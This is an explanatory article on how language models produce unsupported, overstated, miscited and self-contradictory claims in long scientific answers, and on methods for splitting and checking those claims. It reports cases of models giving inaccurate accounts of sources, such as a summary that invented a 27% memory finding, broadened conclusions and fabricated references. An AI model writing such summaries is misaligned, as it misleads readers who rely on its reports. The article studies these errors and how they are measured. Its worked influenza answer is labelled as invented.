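# Unsupported and contradictory claims in long scientific answers from language models

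## What goes wrong in long scientific answers

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which they learn to do from very large collections of writing. People use the best-known ones, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarise research papers and answer scientific questions. Because the answers read well, it is hard to tell which claims are false or unsupported. Researchers call these errors hallucinations and have written many papers on how to find, repair and prevent them.

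In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper that Illingworth and Kirsten Jack had written in 2018 (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*). According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study that has nothing on memory and doesn't contain that figure. It reports on poetry workshops with two community groups, people living with mental health needs in Manchester and asylum seekers and refugees in Bristol. The participants wrote poems about environmental change, and the researchers analysed the poems for what the participants knew and thought about it. The summary also gave the paper's year as 2019.

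Illingworth was using the top model of the time and caught the error only because the paper was Illingworth's own. Anyone else would have had to open the paper to catch it. Illingworth remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence seem as if someone has checked it.

### Why length matters

Some questions can be answered with one claim, a statement that one can judge true or false by itself, and a single look-up settles them. A long-form answer runs to a paragraph or more and connects several claims. *SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of epidemic forecasting, where the forecaster has to consider together how easily the disease spreads, how long it incubates, how ill it makes people, the season, the make-up of the population and who meets whom. An answer can be wrong about any one of these, and they also depend on one another. Faster spread should usually bring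 an earlier peak, so an answer that predicts both fast spread and a late peak needs to explain why, even if a respectable paper supports each claim.

More claims also mean more chances of error. Suppose that each claim is right 95% of the time and that errors are independent. An answer of eight claims is entirely right about 66% of the time, and an answer of twenty claims about 36%. Real errors are not independent, since an early mistake tends to lead to others, so these figures only illustrate that longer answers are more likely to contain an error. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which longer answers contained more factual errors. The paper itself scores unverifiable, overclaimed and wrongly attributed claims separately.

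Answers whose parts don't fit together are harder to count, but scientists who know the material recognise them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers to pick three papers of their own and write twelve questions about them. A system built on Mixtral-8x7B, a fairly small open model, answered from passages of those papers. Five of the ten noticed, unprompted, answers that contradicted themselves. Eight noticed disconnected answers, for example ones that described one paper after another without linking them. In one answer the system referred to a theme in "all three papers" although it had four, and then used content found only in the fourth. Mixtral is far behind current models, so the list of error types is more useful today than the counts.

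### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact although it is false, lacks support, or conflicts with its source or with the rest of the answer. Not everyone shares this broad definition, and the definition used determines what a reported hallucination rate measures.

Most writers separate factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, such as a paper the user has supplied. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) takes this distinction from earlier work on summaries, and also records a rival usage in which the source serves as the "fact", so that the two words mean the same thing. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) bases its classification on the distinction. A model that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone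 makes a factuality error. A model makes a faithfulness error if it writes that the Nile rises in mountain ranges when summarizing a user's text that places the river's source in the Great Lakes region.

An answer can be true even though it contradicts the source the model was given. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage giving Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model correctly replies that he is a fictional character with no real address, which contradicts the passage.

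For science, the more worrying case is the opposite one, in which a summary is faithful to a paper that itself claims too much. Isch, Dörr and colleagues examined 194,631 cross-sectional articles, which study people at a single point in time and so can seldom show that one thing causes another. On average over 1980 to 2024, 46% of the articles had causal language in the title or abstract, and the yearly rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60%, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). In a stricter comparison, the team matched individual claims with their counterparts in the abstracts of 100 articles and found that 26.8% were causal overreach, according to the news site Silicon Canals. Even at this lower rate, a model that repeats abstracts perfectly will repeat many overstatements.

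Contradictions inside an answer fit neither heading well. Huang and colleagues file them under faithfulness, although a reader can find one by comparing two sentences of the same answer, without consulting a source. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logically contradictory content in their definition of hallucination. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model solving 2x + 3 = 11, which correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Their description of the example mistakenly gives the model's wrong answer as x = 4, which is the correct solution.

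The sharpest disagreement is over claims that are correct but unsupported. Liu and colleagues classify every claim as true, false or unknown, using a stated reference and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources disagree. An answer counts as a hallucination only if at least one claim is false; unknown claims are not enough. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, has a stricter rule: a statement that nothing in the model's training data supports is a hallucination even if it happens to be right. Few people outside the company that built a model could apply that test, since they cannot search the training data. Liu and colleagues' definition is cleaner for measurement. But checking an unsupported claim takes the same work whether it turns out true or false, which is a good reason to count such claims, as long as nobody reads "unsupported" as "false".

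The 27% figure attributed to Illingworth's paper shows why the wording needs care. It is false that the paper proved poetry improves memory by 27%, but the paper is not evidence for or against the effect itself.

The choice of reference also has practical consequences. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 instances that a verifier had flagged as errors in answers about European heart-disease guidelines. Only 284 were true hallucinations. The verifier was wrong in 235, and the rest were differences between sources (50) or version mismatches (37).

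### Four forms of error

An *unsupported claim* is one that the chosen evidence does not bear out, though other evidence may. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reference text does not include that date, but Austen did finish a first version of the novel that year, so a checker who deleted the date as false would have introduced an error.

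A claim based on real evidence can still be *overstated*, meaning broader or more certain than the evidence allows. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes of wording: from a stated group or quantity to a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), from past tense to present, and from a description to a recommendation. For medical articles, the odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by expert writers.

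Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in ChatGPT-4o's summaries of 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts contained such a conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries after a plain request and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee count departures from the source, which are not always factual errors. As they acknowledge, the evidence sometimes warrants a present-tense sentence. They ran their latest tests in March 2025, but the problem has persisted in later models. Isch and colleagues found in 2026, with five models, that summaries can drop hedges and add causal claims where the article had reported only an association.

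*False or misused citations* either refer to work that does not exist or cite real work that does not show what the answer claims. The two kinds call for different checks. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a scholarly society for research on language and computing, found more than 100 papers accepted for its 2026 conference that cited nonexistent literature, and human experts confirmed each case (*Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, ACL, 2026). Readers do not reliably notice invented citations unless they look for them. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, one of the ten scientists noticed invented citation details unprompted, even though the questions concerned their own papers. With a checklist, eight did according to the table of results, though the text names only five.

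*Claims that contradict each other* cannot all be true, so a reader can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which. An answer without contradictions can still be entirely wrong. One question in Martin-Boyle and colleagues concerned "BVI noise", where BVI is a helicopter research term for blade-vortex interaction. The system expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem" and gave an internally consistent but wrong explanation of the noise based on that mistake.

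How common each form is depends heavily on the task. Illingworth reports that invented references have almost disappeared, and that the usual fault now is a summary that goes beyond what a real source says. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a study of AI agents that write research papers, includes an audit of five finished papers that found a similar pattern. Human checkers found one error in 618 checks of numbers and five in 179 checks of claims. The claim errors that remained were overstatements, which drew conclusions about a wider class of methods or settings than the study had tested.

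The cardiology answers had quite different errors. Of the 59 hallucinations that experts confirmed, 42.4% were wrong numerical thresholds, 23.7% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10.2% were fabricated attributions. The most likely explanation is that an agent writing up its own experiment can copy the results, whereas a model answering a medical question has to give the exact threshold for the right kind of patient.

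A single hallucination rate for "AI" would hide differences between tasks and between models. Models make hardly any errors on some tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave long answers to 75 questions about cancer research papers without any hallucinations or distortions. Two smaller models, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made a few errors, all misreadings of specialised methods.

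### The influenza answer

The following answer is an invented example, and its figures do not describe a real influenza season. Several details (the 2.2, the 10%, and the October 7 start) match an influenza question in Xu and colleagues' test set. In the example, a health official asks how the coming season will go and whether closing schools would help, and the reply makes eight claims.

- C1: In a population without immunity, each patient would infect 2.2 others.
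- C2: At the start of the season, 10% of people are immune.
- C3: Early in the season each patient infects 1.4 others, with immunity the only brake on the spread.
- C4: Hospital cases will peak seven weeks after the season starts on October 7.
- C5: Hospitals will be fullest in mid-January.
- C6: Cold, dry air causes every winter epidemic.
- C7: Closing schools halves transmission. (The answer cites a paper here. The paper exists, but its authors measured only children's contacts.)
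- C8: Hospital cases will peak at 1,500. (The answer gives no source.)

The number in C8 may be right, but nothing in the answer gives a reason to believe it, so a checker should mark the claim as unsupported.

C6 is overstated. Laboratory experiments suggest that influenza spreads more easily in cold, dry air, and they would support a claim limited to that. But "causes every" rules out other factors, such as waning immunity, new strains and people crowding indoors.

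C7 has a misused citation. The cited paper exists, so only someone who read it would find that it doesn't support the claim. Fewer contacts among children may well slow an epidemic, but the size of the effect depends on the adults, whom the researchers did not measure. Like C8, the claim could still be true.

C4 and C5 contradict each other, so at most one of their dates is right. Seven weeks after October 7 is November 25, which is about seven weeks before mid-January. Beds can keep filling after new admissions peak, but seven weeks is far too long a gap for a disease that usually keeps people in hospital for days. Deleting C5 would make the answer consistent about its peak, but it wouldn't show that November 25 is correct.

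Three or more claims can be impossible together even though any two of them are compatible. The influenza answer also contains a conflict of this kind, which a reader can find with a short calculation using only information in the answer.

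## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one

Most automatic checkers take an answer apart and check its claims one at a time. This became the usual approach after Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, a method for scoring biographies written by language models, in 2023. Later methods differ in detail, but most go through these steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, usually by asking a language model to do it.
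2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Drop whatever nobody could check, such as advice and opinions.
4. Fetch evidence for each claim from Wikipedia, a web search or a collection of papers.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim. An LLM judge, meaning a language model in the role of checker, usually does this.
6. Combine the judgements into a score for the whole answer.

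FActScore measures factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. The original method leaves out steps 2 and 3. This matters little in a biography, where nearly every sentence states a fact about the same person, but scientific answers are harder to split.

### How splitting changes a claim

C3 in the influenza answer reads: "Early in the season each patient infects 1.4 others, with immunity the only brake on the spread." A careless splitter would turn it into "Early in the season each patient infects 1.4 others" and "Immunity is the only brake on the spread". Neither is a claim in the answer, because the part about immunity is a condition on the 1.4 figure. Without that condition, a checker could accept the 1.4 based on a study from a town where the schools had closed and people were staying at home, although C3 is about spread without such measures. The sentence about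 immunity is false as a general statement, so the answer would lose a point for an assumption. Whether C3 is compatible with C1 and C2 also depends on the condition.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, call claims like these "too atomic". Their example is a model's biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A checker could mark the bare claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" as supported because of evidence about someone else with the same name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this mistake. Adding her birth date and club as well would make the claim harder to verify, since few documents that mention the medal would include those details. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend adding only enough detail to identify the subject, so that as many documents as possible could still support the claim.

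Gunjal and Durrett also measured how often rewriting adds too much, using 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. Where a rewritten claim had gained a second fact, they had a model write an article that supported the rest of the answer but left that fact out. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13% of all the claims went from supported to unsupported because of the extra fact. With a more restrictive prompt, 4% did. They then read these cases and judged that the claim contained too much in 72.5% of those from the simple prompt and 43.8% of those from the restrictive one.

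Another way to protect conditions is to split less. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only "verifiable claims", each of which describes one event or state with the details it needs, such as time and place. It would keep C3 whole. It also skips lines such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", which earlier methods tried to verify. Three annotators compared its claim lists with those of SAFE, another 2024 method, which had extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". They preferred VeriScore's lists in 334 of 360 judgements.

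Some claims lose their meaning when split, however carefully it is done. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether one led to the other. Much of science consists of causal claims like this. C6, "Cold, dry air causes every winter epidemic", could be split into the statements that winter air is cold and dry and that influenza epidemics come in winter. Both are true of temperate countries, but neither contains the original overstatement.

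*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) attaches the conditions to a core claim and scores each part separately. C3 would become the core claim that each patient infects 1.4 others, with two qualifiers, "early in the season" and "immunity the only brake". If the evidence supported everything except the condition about immunity, C3 would earn two points out of three. Partial credit makes sense when an answer gives the right population for France and the wrong year, but less sense for C3, because the right number under the wrong condition is a different result. The measured gain is also small. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, using the 2026 model Qwen3.5-397B, TriQua's scores differed from human annotators' scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore.

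### How many claims an answer contains

Methods produce very different numbers of claims from the same text because there is no agreed place to stop splitting. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several splitting methods to biographies written by twelve models. The average ranged from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography in the comparison cited by Gunjal and Durrett. For their own method, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues showed a model 21 sentences that they had split by hand until each piece stated one property of one thing or one relation between two things. This method averaged 42.3 claims per biography, counting only those that the original sentence supports.

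The same biographies received different FActScores depending on the splitter. If a biography contains one false detail, and that detail appears in only one claim, precision is 95% when the splitter produces 20 claims and 97.6% when it produces 42. A splitter can also lower the score by repeating one mistake in several overlapping claims. A reported precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which splitter was used.

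Models rarely invent claims when splitting an answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. That check would not have caught a claim like the shortened C3, which is readable but has lost its condition.

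Agreement with human splitters is much weaker, at least among older models. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, had people split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims, about ten per answer. The annotators first set aside opinions and instructions, which left 2,484 of 2,907 sentences. Among the small open models and GPT-3.5, the best at reproducing the human claims was a Llama 3 model trained on 350 of the answers. It scored 41 out of 100 on exact matches and about 64 when near matches counted. Some of the mismatches must be harmless rewording. But Zhang and colleagues also require a claim to be indivisible, to keep the meaning of the original and to make sense without context, and C3 shows that these requirements can conflict.

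### Finding evidence and judging it

FActScore checks the claims in a biography against a single Wikipedia page, the one about the biography's subject, so it can reject true claims that are supported elsewhere. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. FActScore rejects the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because that fact is on the film's page, not the actor's. On 786 claims from biographies, FActScore agreed with the majority of three human annotators 70% of the time. A method by Zhao and colleagues that searches the web when Wikipedia offers no support agreed 89% of the time.

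VeriScore enters each claim as a Google search query and gives the judge the titles and short extracts of up to ten results, without opening the pages. A claim passes only if the results support every part of it. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims on this basis. The search results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 3%. For the other 42%, the results were inconclusive, nearly always because they did not mention some part of the claim or the connection between its parts. For example, one claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but no result mentioned both stuffed tigers and that period.

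Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". In practice, the label mostly means that a quick search didn't settle the claim. A search would settle very little in the influenza answer, because C4, C5 and C8 are forecasts, and a search made before the season could at best find other people's forecasts.

Sources also disagree with one another. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) handles this by calculating a probability for each claim instead of asking a judge for a verdict. Each claim starts at 0.5, and each retrieved passage starts at 0.99 because the method assumes that its sources are reliable. A language model then estimates how likely a given passage is to support or contradict a given claim, and the method combines these estimates.

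In the worked example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and a second contradicts it with probability 0.9. Ignoring the small chance that the passages themselves are wrong, the weight for "true" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim is therefore true with probability 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.31; the full calculation gives 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second, but neither supports nor contradicts the claim, raises the probability to 0.59, which is enough for the claim to pass.

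On the 157 labelled biographies, with Llama 3.1 70B as the underlying model, FactReasoner's precision differed from the human figure by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for FActScore and 27 for VeriScore. Nearly all of the gain came from comparing each claim with every passage retrieved for the whole answer, since a passage retrieved for one claim often helps verify or refute another. Comparing the passages with each other, as in the worked example, added almost nothing on this material and requires the most model calls. For an answer with 20 claims and 60 passages, the simpler methods need 20 calls, comparing every claim with every passage needs about 1,200, and comparing the passages with each other needs about 3,600 more. FactReasoner still does not compare the claims with one another, so it would not detect that C4 and C5 conflict.

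The same experiments show how much the share of accepted claims depends on the judging step. Marinescu and colleagues scored answers to 200 history questions, keeping the claims, the Wikipedia passages and the underlying model fixed. FActScore's prompt accepted 69% of the claims. FactReasoner accepted 45%, and a version of it that uses less computation, comparing each claim only with the passages fetched for that claim, accepted 21%. When web results replaced Wikipedia, the figures were 82%, 76% and 53%. These answers have no human labels, so nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth.

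### Why precision alone is not enough

A model can reach perfect precision by making one safe claim and stopping. VeriScore therefore uses a measure called F1@K, which SAFE introduced and which also takes the number of supported claims into account. Let N be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the evidence supports, and K the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. Then:

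- precision P = S / N
- recall R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose K is 16. A short answer contains four claims, all supported, so precision (P) is 1, recall (R) is 4/16 = 0.25, and F1@K is 0.40. A longer answer contains twenty claims, seventeen of them supported, so P is 0.85, R is 1, and F1@K is 0.92. Precision alone would rank the short answer higher, although it has less than a quarter as many supported claims.

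F1@K penalises a model for giving a brief reply even when the question needs only a brief one. In tests by Song and colleagues, two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 56.0 and 43.5 out of 100. The higher-scoring version wrote about sixteen sentences per answer and the other about nine, and Song and colleagues attribute the gap in scores to this difference in length.

F1@K also counts claims regardless of whether they help answer the question. Adding ten true statements about the history of influenza could raise the influenza answer's score, though none of them would help the official decide about schools. Recall in F1@K therefore measures the quantity of claims and indicates little about whether an answer covers what it should.

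The score also depends on the choice of K. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims, supported or not, in the answers of all the models under comparison. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5, takes the median number of supported claims, which sets a lower threshold. Adding models to the comparison can therefore change a score, and scores from papers with different values of K are not comparable.

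### Longer answers are less accurate

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, changing only the requested length. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. Longer answers also make more claims. If a 500-word biography makes five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it contains more than eight times as many errors.

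One of the three explanations they considered is that early errors lead to later ones. To test it, they changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as a birth date, and let GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography was no less accurate after the changed sentence (91.2%) than after the original (90.8%). An error did make the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong, but the effect disappeared after that.

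A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether a short or a long section came before it. This is evidence against another explanation, that models lose accuracy as the text before them grows.

The evidence supported one explanation, that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. GPT-4o was less accurate when it wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life than when it split the 400 words between two parts. For early life and personal life, precision was 82.5% when each was covered separately and 85.4% when they were covered together.

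The result about early errors may not apply to scientific answers, because a wrong transmission rate changes every forecast calculated from it, while a wrong birth date doesn't affect the list of someone's films. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the size of the drop may differ in newer models. Asking for a longer answer on a narrow topic tends to produce filler, so it makes sense to check the filler first.

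### SciFactCheck: a test on scientific topics

Most of the results so far come from biographies. Abu Ahmad and colleagues built SciFactCheck to test how well models write about science, and whether extra training on scientific papers makes them more accurate. It has 2,500 prompts, 500 in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Each prompt asks for a 200-word paragraph about a concept, such as silver nanoparticles or the gig economy. The concepts come from highly cited survey papers and, for the humanities, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

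Eighteen models took the test. Seven are scientific models, which their developers made by training a general model further on scientific material, and the test includes the general model behind each one. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the paragraphs in two ways. OpenFActScore, an open version of FActScore, checked each claim against the survey or encyclopedia article from which the concept came. VeriScore checked the claims against Google results, with K set at 19, for only eight of the models because of the cost. (A separate measure, CiteVal, concerns citations.)

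No model did well on everything. OpenFActScore averages ranged from 0.58 for Perplexity's Sonar to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B, and VeriScore averages ranged from 0.55 for Sonar to 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini. Sonar searches the web before it answers, but this evidently didn't improve its scores here.

Overall, the scientific models scored slightly lower than the general ones, with a median OpenFActScore of 0.632 versus 0.667 and a median VeriScore of 0.600 versus 0.647. With thousands of paragraphs in each group, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. They also vary between pairs of models. In the table, each arrow points from the general model's median to the median of the scientific model built on it.

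| Scientific model | General model | OpenFActScore | VeriScore | Wording | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciLitLLM1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.684 → 0.600 | 0.611 → 0.556 | less assertive | lower |
| SciLitLLM1.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.690 → 0.615 | not run | less assertive | higher |
| S1-Base-8B | Qwen3-8B | 0.706 → 0.630 | not run | more assertive | lower |
| S1-Base-32B | Qwen3-32B | 0.680 → 0.625 | not run | more assertive | higher |
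| OpenScholar-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.683 → 0.650 | 0.619 → 0.651 | no clear change | lower |
| SciTulu-7B | Tulu-2-7B | 0.647 → 0.651 | not run | more assertive | lower |
| SciTulu-70B | Tulu-2-70B | 0.682 → 0.684 | 0.688 → 0.688 | more assertive | higher |

The SciLitLLM and S1-Base models scored clearly lower on OpenFActScore than their base models, while the two SciTulu models scored about the same as theirs. OpenScholar, the only scientific model that retrieves papers before writing, scored lower than its base model when claims were checked against the survey article and higher when they were checked against the web. Overall, scientific training did not improve factuality, but whether it made models worse depended on the model family. The developers also used different training data and methods, so the comparison can't show what caused the lower scores. Abu Ahmad and colleagues raise the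 possibility that further training overwrites facts the model had already learned.

The last two columns show two kinds of confidence. One is a program's rating, from 1 to 6, of how certain each paragraph's wording sounds. The other, internal confidence, is the average probability that the model assigned to the words it wrote. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific models are less confident internally but more assertive in their wording, perhaps because they have picked up the style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. The combined figures fit this conclusion, but only two of the seven pairs, those of S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B, show both changes, and the changes in wording are less than a tenth of a point on the six-point scale. Assertive wording did not correlate with either factuality score, so readers can't judge how much of a paragraph is supported by how sure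 it sounds.

All of these models are small or old by 2026 standards. The newest general models in the set are from the Qwen3 family, from 2025, and the SciTulu models are based on Llama 2, from 2023. The scores are therefore little evidence of how a current leading model would respond to the same prompts.

### When the human checkers disagree

The human part of the study tests the checking method, so it applies to newer models as well. Abu Ahmad and colleagues took 958 claims from paragraphs by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar and recruited two annotators for each field, all with at least a bachelor's degree in it. The annotators decided whether each claim was worth checking scientifically and, if so, whether the survey article and VeriScore's search extracts supported it.

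The annotators agreed on whether to check a claim 77% of the time, and on whether the evidence supported it 72% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and dividing it by the largest value that difference could have. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was low for both questions, at 0.29 for whether to check a claim and 0.30 for whether the evidence supported it.

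The annotators disagreed more about what to check than the 77% agreement rate suggests. Both wanted to check 654 of the claims. At least one wanted to drop each of the other 304, but they agreed on dropping fewer than a third of those. One disputed claim was that silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants, which doesn't say what the coatings are superior to. Another was that migration caused by climate change can create fertile ground for conflict. One annotator took this to mean any sort of conflict, and the other found the claim too vague. Sentences like these are ordinary in scientific prose, and step 3 of the standard procedure requires a program to decide which of them to check.

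Agreement between annotators on factuality varied widely by field, with a kappa of 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the arts and humanities. VeriScore's overall kappa with the annotators was 0.27, almost as high as theirs with each other, though the annotators had read the same search extracts that VeriScore used. OpenFActScore, which relied on the survey article alone, had a kappa of 0.05. Its verdicts matched the annotators' on 61% of claims, compared with about 59% expected by chance.

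The two automatic scores hardly agree with each other either, with a correlation of 0.22 across 15,000 paragraphs. This is partly because of the evidence they use. A survey article leaves out many true things, and a web search brings in sources that no scientist would cite, such as Facebook, which supplied more evidence for the arts and humanities than any other site.

These error rates affect every score built by splitting and checking. A checker that misjudged 20% of claims, whether true or false, would report that 77% of an answer's claims were true when 95% were, and 71% when 85% were. (VeriScore disagreed with the annotators on 31% of claims.) The reported level would be far too low, and a real gap of ten points between two systems would shrink to six. Out of 100 claims in the better answer, the checker would flag 23, of which only four would be false. The verifier in the audit of cardiology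 answers did considerably better, although fewer than half of the errors it flagged were real.

Given enough answers, random mistakes of this kind still leave the better system ahead, but systematic ones may not. If training on papers makes a model write narrower and more technical claims, surveys and search extracts will cover fewer of them, and its score will fall even if it makes no more false statements. Nobody has ruled this out as an explanation for part of the gap in SciFactCheck.

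Agreement can be higher, though. When Song and colleagues had three people judge 50 claims, mostly on everyday and historical topics, against search results, their agreement was 0.73 on a version of kappa for several annotators. On the ChatGPT biographies, scores from VeriScore run with 2026 models correlated with human scores at 0.88 to 0.89. It is easier to get a high correlation between scores for whole answers than high agreement on single claims, but the contrast is still large. The method works well for short factual claims that a web page can settle, and of the five fields, the life sciences come closest to that. For other scientific text, the scores are best used to compare systems on identical questions, with the same splitter and the same evidence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting several measures that draw on different sources, which would at least show readers when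 the measures disagree.

### Can models find errors without looking anything up?

An easier method is to give a model the whole answer and ask whether anything in it is wrong. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,001 answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit. They used a model to insert an error into each answer, either by reversing a statement or swapping a term for a similar one. One altered answer, about ageing, said that cells copy RNA instead of DNA when they replicate. Human annotators kept only the altered answers that were coherent and definitely wrong.

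Nine models then tried to detect, locate and correct the errors from memory. GPT-4o was the strongest overall, but on detection, where guessing would get half of the questions right, it scored 67% and Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller open model, scored 71%. When GPT-4o saw the original and altered answers side by side and had to choose the faulty one, its accuracy dropped to 60%. The drop is unexpected, because the two texts differ only where the error is. Gemma-3-12B improved with the side-by-side comparison, from 65% to 71%.

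Correcting the errors was even harder. When Wang and colleagues marked the swapped term in the text and asked for the right one, GPT-4o gave the original term in 28% of cases. This figure somewhat understates its accuracy, because the scoring required the exact original wording and would have rejected a correct synonym. The paper reports Gemma-3-27B's rate inconsistently, as 44% in the text and 24% in the results table.

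These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had no search tool, so the percentages may not hold for current systems that can look things up. Planted errors also differ somewhat from the errors models make themselves. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help in these tests. Gemma-3-27B's score for detecting errors fell from 0.71 to 0.64 when the prompt included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lacked the relevant knowledge, which reasoning does not supply.

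The models were also poor at locating errors. GPT-4o found 66% of the reversed statements but only 47% of the swapped terms, and no other model found more of the latter. Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 wrong guesses by the open models and found that 61% pointed to text unrelated to the error, often a prominent technical term that was correct. Someone who used these guesses to repair an answer would often have changed a correct passage and left the error in place.

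## Checking whether cited papers exist and say what is claimed

When a claim comes with a citation, a checker can look up the cited work instead of searching for evidence. The checker must then establish whether the work exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the answer states the claim more strongly than the work supports.

C7 in the influenza answer is the claim that closing schools halves transmission. Looking up the cited paper's title, authors and identifier in a database of publications confirms that the paper exists, so C7 passes the first check. Someone then has to read the paper to see whether it supports the claim, and C7 fails this second check because the researchers measured only children's contacts.

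To check whether a claim is too strong, the reader works out what the cited paper would support. Suppose the paper reports that children had half as many contacts while their schools were closed. It would support "In one study, children had half as many contacts while schools were closed, which may slow an epidemic". That claim is weaker than C7, which gives a figure for transmission.

### Looking up the reference

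In the SciFactCheck study, Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked each model to list references for the paragraph it had just written, and scored the lists with a metric called CiteVal. The program looks up each reference in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, in two ways:

- If the reference has a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, the program retrieves the title registered under it and compares that with the cited title.
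- It also searches for the cited title and compares it with the closest of the first ten results.

A reference counts as valid if either comparison gives a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the titles are identical. The score uses the F1@K formula, with valid references in place of supported claims and K set to 5, the median number of references across all prompts and models.

A model that lists ten references, four of them real, has a precision of 4/10 = 0.4 and a recall of 4/5 = 0.8, so it scores 0.53. A model that lists only three references, all real, scores 0.75.

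Sonar, which searches the web, had the highest average at 0.45, and SciTulu-7B had the lowest at 0.01. All seven scientific models scored lower than the general models they were built on.

To test the method, an annotator checked 115 references from two of the models by hand. CiteVal was right about 104 of them, an accuracy of 0.90. Most of its mistakes were accepting references that did not exist, which made up eight of the 39 it accepted. Only 35 of the 115 references were real, and ten of those were unrelated to the topic. Only six of the 115 included a DOI, so nearly all the checks relied on the title.

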